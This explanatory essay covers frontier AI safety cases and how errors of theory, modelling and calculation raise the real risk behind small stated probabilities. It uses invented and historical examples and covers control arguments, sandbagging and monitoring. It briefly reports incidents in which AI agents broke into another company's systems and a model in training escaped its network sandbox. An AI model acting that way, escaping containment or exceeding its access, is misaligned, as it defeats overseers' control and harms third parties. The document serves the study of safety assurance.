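# Theory, modelling and calculation errors in AI developers' safety arguments

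## What is a safety case, and how is one put together?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. Since about 2024, researchers and AI developers have been working out how to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for thinking it is safe enough to release a model, or to continue training one, so that other people can examine those reasons. It usually concludes with a statement about risk, which sometimes includes a numerical estimate. If the argument contains errors of theory, modelling or calculation, that estimate deserves less trust than it seems to, however small it is.

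Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments give reasons to think the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert judgements, records) supports the arguments. The scope specifies the model, users, safeguards and time period that the case covers. They place the burden of proof on the developer and treat a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. They also insist that a safety case is about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, and "the design follows the standard" describes a product. To make a safety case from either claim, someone must explain why it makes the risk acceptable.

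Authors differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1% as an example of a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe during the deployment period, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample safety case with a ceiling of one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more. Both figures are illustrative and they cover different periods, but they differ by about four orders of magnitude for harms of roughly similar size. An argument that comfortably supports the looser ceiling may fall far short of supporting the stricter one.

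A safety case covers one model, whereas a safety framework is a developer's policy for all its frontier models, stating which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer could write a safety case that relies on its framework ("this model is below all our capability thresholds"), but Buhl and colleagues point out that it would also have to show that a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

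### Where the practice comes from

Histories of the safety case often begin with British nuclear regulation under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Buhl and colleagues trace it more broadly to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Regulators in those industries had traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about whether its own plant was safe. The safety case required companies to do that thinking. Clymer and colleagues count six British industries that use the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on that industrial history to rethink how AI developers should make safety cases.

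Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they improve safety, and that such evidence is hard to get because the relevant accidents are rare. Most practitioners think safety cases work. Some critics think they give false assurance, because an adequate safety case is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

### A small safety case, built from the top

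Suppose a software company wants to let an AI coding agent work on its product. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code with little supervision. This one will work for six months inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that holds the company's source code but no customer data and has no internet connection. An engineer will read every change the agent proposes before it goes into the product.

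The company starts with the top-level claim, the statement the safety case has to establish. This claim must specify a harm, a period and a maximum probability. Here, it is that the agent has less than a 1% chance of causing a severe incident in this set-up over these six months. A severe incident is a leak of customer data or an outage of more than a day.

Nobody can test that sentence directly, so the company's next job is to work out how a severe incident could come about. A description of who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps, is a threat model. The company comes up with two. In one, the agent gets out of the sandbox and reaches the live servers. In the other, the agent writes a damaging change, an engineer approves it, and the change goes out to customers. From these the company derives three sub-claims:

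1. The chance of a severe incident through escape from the sandbox is at most 0.1%.
2. The chance of a severe incident through a damaging change that gets past review is at most 0.8%.
3. All other routes together add less than 0.1%.

A warrant is the reason why a set of smaller claims, or a piece of evidence, supports the claim above it. Here the warrant is a rule of elementary probability: the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chances in these three statements sum to less than 1%, which supports the claim above them.

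The company's evidence for the first sub-claim is its configuration records and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system or its safeguards fail. Security staff spend two weeks trying to get the agent out of the sandbox, without success. They judge the remaining chance of escape to be 0.1%, which is an expert opinion and not a measurement.

The second sub-claim rests on some arithmetic. From trials, the company estimates a one in five chance that the agent will write a severely damaging change at some point in the six months. It then slips 50 damaging changes of its own into the engineers' ordinary review work. The engineers stop 48 and miss two, a miss rate of 4%. Leaving aside the possibility of several damaging changes, the chance that one gets through is

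0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

This step also has an easily overlooked warrant. The company assumes that engineers who miss 4% of planted changes will miss about 4% of the agent's changes, but the test does not show this.

The third sub-claim has the least support. It rests on some people having tried and failed to think of further routes to a severe incident.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would break a step of the argument. For example, the engineers took their test in the first week, when the agent was new and they read its work carefully. By the third month, they have approved hundreds of good changes and have begun to skim. If they miss one damaging change in five, the calculation becomes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the risk by this route alone is 4%, four times the ceiling on total risk. The top-level claim is then false, even though all the evidence in the file is still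 accurate.

The company cannot reasonably keep the 1% figure without answering the defeater. It can repeat the planted-change test in the third month without telling anyone, shorten the period that the claim covers to a few weeks, or have a second engineer read every change. It can also find that the doubt is correct and withdraw the claim.

A real deployment is much bigger than this example. Clymer and colleagues consider developers that run millions of copies of a model, along with monitoring software and staff, and they describe the work in six steps. The developer first defines this whole system and the decision at hand, then lists the unacceptable outcomes, and then justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model. Next, it divides the system into subsystems, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it, and assesses whether any subsystem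 could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own. Finally, it assesses whether several subsystems could do so together. The invented company skipped the last step. If it had run twenty agents on the same code, it would have had to consider whether one agent's harmless change might combine with another's into a harmful one.

### Claims, arguments, evidence

The invented safety case follows the claims-arguments-evidence layout. In a diagram, the top-level claim is at the top, the sub-claims are below it and the evidence is at the bottom. An "argument" box between each level and the next contains the warrant. These boxes are the layout's main advantage over an ordinary test report. In a test report, a writer can put "48 of 50 stopped" next to "review is effective" and leave the reader to supply the connection. With an argument box to fill in, the writer has to explain why the result supports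 the claim, and somebody may then notice that the test took place in week one.

The main alternative is Goal Structuring Notation, which Clymer and colleagues adopt because British standards recommend it. It is a flow chart in which rectangles hold the claims, called goals, and parallelograms hold the strategies, which explain how the author plans to get from a goal to the smaller goals under it. In the coding-agent case, the top strategy would be "argue over each route to a severe incident". Clymer and colleagues also allow the author to give each box a probability and combine these into an estimate for the whole case. The two notations carry much the same content, and neither provides a way to check it, including whether a warrant is weak or strong.

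### The main families of argument

Of the company's two main sub-claims, one relies on a sandbox to prevent the agent from causing harm and the other relies on a reviewer. There are other ways to argue that an AI system is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four categories, and safety cases currently rely mainly on three of them.

An inability argument says that the system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm, even with nothing in its way. Direct tests are often out of the question, since no developer can ask a model to help release a real pathogen and see what happens. Developers therefore use proxy tasks, test tasks that stand in for a dangerous real task. Clymer and colleagues set out the reasoning in full, and it has more premises than one might expect:

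- A red team works out which strategies a user or the model itself could follow to cause the harm if nobody restricted the model.
- The team designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) specifically to pass them.
- Such fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
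- The model will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of deployment.
- The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model will be.

The fine-tuning is meant to bring out abilities that a model may have but not show when simply asked. One possible reason for the gap is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Clymer and colleagues regard the last premise as especially hard to justify, because users will build software around the model, called scaffolding, that makes it more capable, and a red team of a few people is unlikely to find the best version first. Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch is also an inability argument, address a related problem by including a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for some additional training. Once the margin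 is used up, the developer has to write a new safety case.

In a control argument, such as the coding-agent case, the developer accepts that the system might be able to cause the harm but claims that the safeguards around it prevent this. The standard form has two parts: the safeguards impose certain restrictions, and neither the model nor its users can get round them. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to assume the worst, that some copies of the model and some users are already pursuing the best strategy available to them. The invented company met this standard when its red team attacked the sandbox as an adversary would, but its planted changes did not necessarily resemble what a capable agent would write to slip something past a reviewer.

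A trustworthiness argument grants that the system could cause the harm even with the safeguards in place, but claims that it will not because it is disposed to behave as its developer intends. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tests, from which it is difficult to infer good behaviour in use. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests. For example, if users put more effort into tricking the model than the testers did, they will find tricks that the testers missed. Some inputs that trigger very bad behaviour may also be too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up among millions of users. Finally, a model might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that ruling out this last possibility would probably require fundamental advances in research.

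The remaining category, deference, applies when people can no longer follow the details themselves. The developer then relies on other AI systems, which it has already shown to be trustworthy, to judge whether the new one is safe. Any weakness in the argument that those systems are trustworthy also weakens the deference argument.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these categories in order as models become more powerful, starting with inability, then control, trustworthiness and finally deference. That seems right as a rough forecast, because each new capability removes some of the grounds for an inability argument. In practice, a safety case will mix the categories, using a different one for each threat model.

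### What developers had committed to by late 2026

The large developers adopted parts of the safety case approach before they adopted all of it. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's policy of the time as requiring "an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. This was effectively a safety case, but Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The third version, in force since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, in which the company gives its own assessment of the risks from its models. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve.

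OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, the guidelines cover only training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

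The technical documentation must cover alignment training (shaping the model so that it does what its developers intend), containment and live monitoring. The review procedure is more unusual. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team writes a dissent that identifies weaknesses in the safety case and gives its own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case holds. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start a plan to pause every affected run. In the terms of the coding-agent example, the dissenter looks for defeaters, and the pause plan deals with serious ones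 found late.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list but thought that carrying out all of it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried partly about relying on enumerated risks, which is the weakness of the invented company's third sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues' distinction between process and outcome suggests the same conclusion. Sandboxes, alerts and vetoes are measures and procedures, and they become a safety case only when someone uses them to argue that risk is at a particular level.

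By November OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A safety review need not involve a written argument, so this commitment is looser than the one about training runs.

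The account also shows that OpenAI relies on different families of argument at different stages. During research it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, which is a control argument. Once employees start to use the model, it needs wider access to be useful. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, mentions access to the internet, the company's chat system and its code repositories. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and system-level controls. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from control towards trustworthiness over years, as models grew stronger, but OpenAI makes part of that shift with a single model, between training and release.

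The control argument had already failed badly once. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training used a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses to get past the network barrier and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI also signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, whose work it presents as a complement to its safety cases. Its latest proposal would extend the duty to argue for safety to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass an agreed level of capability.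 They leave open who would enforce this. They favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as the main test of capability, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect the gains that a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without passing the agreed level as measured by perplexity, and its developer would not have to argue that it was safe.

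## What are theory, modelling and calculation errors, and how much risk do they add?

When a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, that figure assumes the reasoning behind it is right. People exposed to the system also bear the risk that the reasoning is wrong. *Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) shows how to combine the two risks, though it covers asteroids, climate and particle colliders, not AI developers' safety cases. Its example is a reader who has a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion and must decide what probability to believe.

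### From the stated risk to the real one

Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". An argument is sound, in their sense, if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe with no such condition attached. Elementary probability connects them:

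P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The sign ¬ means "not", so P(¬A) is the chance that the argument is unsound, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if it is. The first product is the report's own figure, slightly reduced. The second is the risk from a flaw in the argument, which no report can fully include. A report can account for the failure of one sub-argument by offering another for the same point, but to account for the failure of the whole argument it would need a further, higher-level argument.

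In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid. They put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They also think catastrophe would be unlikely even with a flawed argument, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second product. If the report's authors worked for another year and brought their figure down to one in a trillion, the reader's figure would still be one in a million. If they concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, as such reports quite often do, the first product would vanish and the second would remain.

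Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, had made the underlying point about colliders in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). Scientists normally ignore very unlikely hypotheses, but he called even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude global catastrophe. Some physicists have offered figures far below one in a billion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major safety study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. No human reasoning is reliable enough to justify using that figure as P(X), because P(X|¬A)P(¬A) would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰.

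An obvious objection is that uncertainty cuts both ways. A flawed argument may have overstated the risk, so it is not clear why doubt should push the figure up. Rearranging the equation shows when it does:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk whenever catastrophe is more likely if the argument is unsound than if it is sound. When the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any value a reader might choose for P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection for estimates in general, and point out that doubt would lower the estimate in a report that called catastrophe almost certain. Their conclusion holds for reports that put the risk very low, as safety cases do.

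The correction also matters less as the stated risk grows. Adding 0.001 of a percentage point barely changes a risk of 10%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. The harm has to be large as well for the correction to matter. An extra one in a million chance deserves attention if the harm is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

Knowing how arguments go wrong helps us estimate P(A). Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model (parameter uncertainty) from uncertainty about the model's form (model uncertainty). Ord and colleagues find this split too crude because it leaves out arithmetical slips, failures of the theory behind the model, and mistakes that people do not know they have made. For example, an analyst who miscopies a number without noticing will not put a range around it to allow for the mistake.

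They therefore divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. Suppose an astronomer wants the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth. Her theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity, which describes how gravity works everywhere and is too general to answer her question alone. To build a model, she combines the theory with the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and decides whether she can ignore the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. She then calculates the probability from the model. Parameter uncertainty becomes part of modelling, along with decisions about what to leave out.

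"Theory" here covers research paradigms and accepted practice as well as mathematical laws. One example is the efficient market hypothesis, which underlies many economic models and is roughly the idea that prices already reflect the available information.

Ord and colleagues judge theories and models by their adequacy rather than their truth. A representation is adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it is adequate for much of engineering and useless for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that predicts only the average global temperature may be adequate for one question but not for another, such as how people in a particular region will live. If they had required truth, nearly every argument would have counted as unsound, and P(¬A) would have been a poor measure of danger. In *Understanding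 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to AI. They want the writers of a safety case to identify its simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision.

With T for "the theories are adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculations are correct", the chance that the argument is sound is

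P(T,M,C) = P(T)P(M|T)P(C).

The middle factor is the chance that the model is adequate given that the theory is. P(C) is not conditional on either because Ord and colleagues assume that people are equally likely to calculate correctly whether or not their theory and model are adequate. All three factors have to be high for the argument to be reliable. If each is 0.9, the chance that the argument is sound is about 0.73.

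### A lost spacecraft and an oversized bomb

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes an example of a calculation error. On the way to Mars, the craft occasionally fired its thrusters to slow its spinning flywheels, and each firing nudged it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of these nudges for the navigators, who used the figures to work out the trajectory. The navigators expected newton-seconds, as the specification required, but the software gave pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so their figure for each nudge was too low by that factor.

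The craft reached Mars in September 1999, after a nine-month flight. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. When they redid the calculation with the corrected figures after the loss, they got 57 kilometres, well below the minimum of 80 that the craft could survive. Correcting the units explained the accident without any change to the laws of motion or the description of the spacecraft.

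Something closer to a modelling fault made the error more damaging. The craft had a lopsided solar array, and sunlight pushing on it made the thrusters fire 10 to 14 times more often than the navigation team expected. Estimates of the path from Doppler data alone (the shift in the frequency of the craft's radio signal) also consistently put the craft closer to the planet than the other estimates did. This was a warning, and people at the working level were worried, but nobody resolved the discrepancy.

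Ord and colleagues' example of a modelling error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout covered 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up 40%, and the designers did not realise how much this fuel would add to the explosion. According to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*, they had missed that neutrons would turn the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically.

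The designers had the nuclear theory they needed, but their model of this bomb left out an important reaction. Ord and colleagues describe it as the decay of lithium-7, which is slightly wrong, since the lithium reacted with neutrons and did not decay by itself. They are still right to classify the designers' mistake as a modelling error. The case also shows that first-rate physicists can make such errors even when the stakes are high.

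### The Brookhaven collider

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried it might destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself. The laboratory commissioned a report from four physicists. As *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts, they declared the catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory and said empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

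The empirical argument was that cosmic rays cause collisions at least as violent as the collider's throughout the universe, and the Moon and the stars are still there. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in reasoning of this kind. People can only ever observe that their own planet has survived. Even if such catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would live in regions that had escaped and would see a long record of survival. By the time their paper appeared, the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument. Ord and colleagues call the earlier model too narrow because it left out this selection effect.

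Tegmark and Bostrom also used evidence less open to this bias, such as the ages of other planets and stars. That evidence does not help with vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and give no warning. For this they used the Earth's relatively late formation, because if vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds happen at most about once in a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's claim that nature triggers such catastrophes at least a thousand times as often as the collider would, and put the collider's risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

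Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, argued that the repair itself contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the rate can't be inferred from the Earth's formation date. The inference works only if a catastrophe can also prevent a planet from forming later in the same place. Vacuum decay plausibly would prevent this, so Kent's objection is weaker in that case, but most of the other mechanisms would not.

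Kent's other objection does not depend on formation dates. He argued that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supported a factor of only ten, not a thousand. Using ten raises the bound a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Ord and colleagues warn that the correction to the flawed safety argument depends on delicate reasoning and a complex model of planet formation, but they do not mention Kent's reply. His reply supports their warning, because it raises a serious objection to that correction.

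In the same debate, three physicists associated with CERN misinterpreted a probability bound. They put the chance of a fast strangelet catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this does not follow. The bound works out to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, and multiplying by 500 million gives 1, so it would allow the near-certain destruction of the Earth at some point in that period. The Brookhaven panel made a similar claim about the same bound in the first version of its report, and withdrew it after Kent's criticism. These look like calculation errors under Ord and colleagues' definitions, because the conclusion would be wrong even if the physics were adequate.

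Kent also insists that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so a bound of one in fifty million does not mean that anyone believes the risk is that large. A reader who substitutes a bound for P(X|A) therefore gets an upper limit on the first product and still has to estimate the second separately.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look for comparable work where somebody has counted the mistakes.

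- Journals retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers in a large database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
- Studies of hospital drug charts found errors in a median of roughly 5% of administrations. Between 15% and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, which makes a dose error rate of about 1 to 2%.
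- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying.
- Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88%.

They treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because most flawed papers are never retracted. From the drug charts, they infer that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, who have more time and probably better arithmetic than hospital staff. None of these rates carries over directly to a physics report or a safety case, but they make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one in a million chance of containing a mistake.

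The rates also mix serious errors with trivial ones, such as wrongly rounded figures, which seldom change a conclusion. An analyst who counts every slip as a flaw will get a high P(¬A), but she should then choose a low P(X|¬A), because most of the arguments she calls unsound will have only harmless flaws. If she counts only slips that could overturn the conclusion, P(¬A) falls and P(X|¬A) rises. Either definition is reasonable if she uses it for both probabilities.

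Length makes matters worse. The CERN group's argument about strangelets takes around 30 steps to reach its bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues suppose that each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error. Then

P(¬A) = 1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%,

which is about 1.5 million times the stated bound. The comparison needs care, because a flaw in the argument is not yet a catastrophe. For the flaws to add no more than the bound itself, P(X|¬A) would have to be below about 7 in 10 million. It may well be that low, since nobody has seen a strangelet and the theoretical case against dangerous ones is strong. But someone has to argue for that value separately, because the 30 steps do not supply it.

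Ord and colleagues say that although any argument can be flawed, offering several independent ones helps a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and nothing makes them fail together, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. They praise a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC for using this approach. The study first argues that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, it argues, a stable black hole would keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, and their charge would have stopped them inside the Earth and other bodies, yet those bodies have survived. If that is wrong too, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or astronomers would see white dwarfs and neutron stars dying much younger than they do.

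Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report should settle the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people at risk, P(X|¬A)P(¬A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15%, and they saw no good case for a number that low. They admit that the figure of 1,000 deaths is arbitrary, but they found no plausible combination of values that met the bound without substantial further argument.

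This reasoning can seem to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one will not destroy the world, and a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss might be enough to rule it out. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel. This works for pencils, but it does not defend, and is not meant to defend, a collider or an AI system for which critics have described a way it could cause catastrophe. Ord and colleagues add that their method is only a weak form of decision theory, so it could mislead only if decision theory were flawed. That answer is less persuasive, because someone who finds the conclusion absurd may take it as evidence against the theory or the probabilities used.

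*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, considers the same objection under the name of Pascal's mugging. It argues that the objection has little bearing on AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That will satisfy people who accept those probabilities, but a developer who has just put the risk at one in a million does not. The discussion with such a developer has to return to how reliable that estimate is.

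### Sorting the faults in an AI safety case

*Probing the improbable* contains no AI example, so the example below applies its definitions to an invented case. Because AI developers call their product a "model", the example uses "system" for the AI and "model" for the developer's description of the situation.

A developer wants to release a system to the public for a year. It claims that the chance of anyone using the system in that time to carry out a cyberattack that kills a thousand people or more is at most 1 in 10,000. The case is an inability argument. The attack has three stages, and in tests on practice versions of them the system succeeded in 1%, 2% and 2.5% of runs. The developer expects 20 groups to try, and works out the risk as

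0.01 × 0.02 × 0.025 × 20 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies such arguments as threshold-based, because they use formal analysis or statistics to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The formula applies most directly to them because they already contain a number for P(X|A).

A fault in a safety argument can usually be classified by what would remove it. If competently redoing the calculations from the same records would remove it, it is a calculation error. If that would not, but a better description of the particular system, its users and its setting would, with the general principles unchanged, it is a modelling error. A fault that would remain after both corrections is a theory error.

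Suppose the program that marks the tests counts crashed runs as failures. The developer recorded 4 successes in 400 runs of the first stage, but 300 of those runs crashed before the system could attempt anything. The success rate is therefore 4 in 100, not 1 in 100, and the stated risk should be 4 in 10,000. This is a calculation error because a second analyst with the same log files would quickly correct it.

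Now suppose that the marking is correct, but the testers gave the system only a few standard tools, while real attackers would connect several copies of it and add software written for breaking into networks. This is a modelling error. Redoing the calculations would not fix it, but the developer could keep the principle that practice results show what the system can do, describe the attackers more accurately and run the tests again. Multiplying the three success rates as if the stages were independent is also a modelling error, because a group skilled enough to pass the first stage would probably do better than average on the second.

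Finally, suppose the principle is wrong. Perhaps a system of this kind can fail the practice versions and still succeed at the real thing, because AI systems find some long real tasks easier than the short exercises designed to represent them. Describing the attackers and their targets in more detail won't help, because the developer will still use the same wrong principle to get from the new results to the conclusion. The developer has made a theory error and needs a different argument.

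The questions sort the historical cases as expected. Correcting the units explains the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, and adding the missing reaction to the description of the bomb corrects the Castle Bravo prediction. The answer to both questions is no for Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, which he made before anyone knew of radioactivity and which Ord and colleagues use as their example of a theory error.

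### How much risk the errors add

Suppose that an outside reader thinks fairly well of the invented case. She gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate and the model a 90% chance if the theory is. For the calculations she chooses 99%, which is what ten simple steps would give at Ord and colleagues' rate of one mistake per thousand. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.846.

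She also needs P(X|¬A), the hardest of these numbers to estimate. She chooses 1%. One way to arrive at it is to suppose that nine flaws in ten are harmless, or made the developer too cautious, and leave practically no risk, while the tenth leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = (0.0001 × 0.846) + (0.01 × 0.154) ≈ 0.00162,

or about 1 in 600. That is 16 times the stated risk, and 95% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

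The developer could now try to improve the argument. The table shows the effect of making one change at a time while keeping the other numbers the same.

| Change to the safety case | Chance that the argument is sound | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 1 in 617 |
| Calculations certainly correct | 85.5% | 1 in 651 |
| Theory certainly adequate | 89.1% | 1 in 848 |
| Model certainly adequate, if the theory is | 94.1% | 1 in 1,451 |
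| Stated risk reduced to 1 in 100,000 | 84.6% | 1 in 648 |

Removing every calculation error lowers the risk by only about 5%, while perfecting the model lowers it by 57%. The last row may surprise developers most. Improving the headline figure tenfold barely lowers the reader's estimate of the risk, although it is the change a developer is most likely to advertise.

These results depend on the invented inputs. If the developer's statistics were as unreliable as the spreadsheets in those audits, checking them would be the first priority. The total is especially sensitive to P(X|¬A). If that probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, the risk is about 1 in 4,200, and if it is 10%, the risk is about 1 in 65. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where to improve than for calculating a final figure.

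The method does not forbid every release. The system's risk of 1 in 617, or 0.16%, is above the 0.1% ceiling that Clymer and colleagues give as an example, but with an adequate model the risk falls to 0.07% and the system passes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a much lower ceiling of one in ten million a year. If P(X|¬A) is 1%, meeting that ceiling requires the chance of an unsound argument to be below 1 in 100,000, and the error rates above give no reason to expect that. To meet such a ceiling, a developer needs several independent arguments, or safeguards that would keep P(X|¬A) very small even if the main argument failed.

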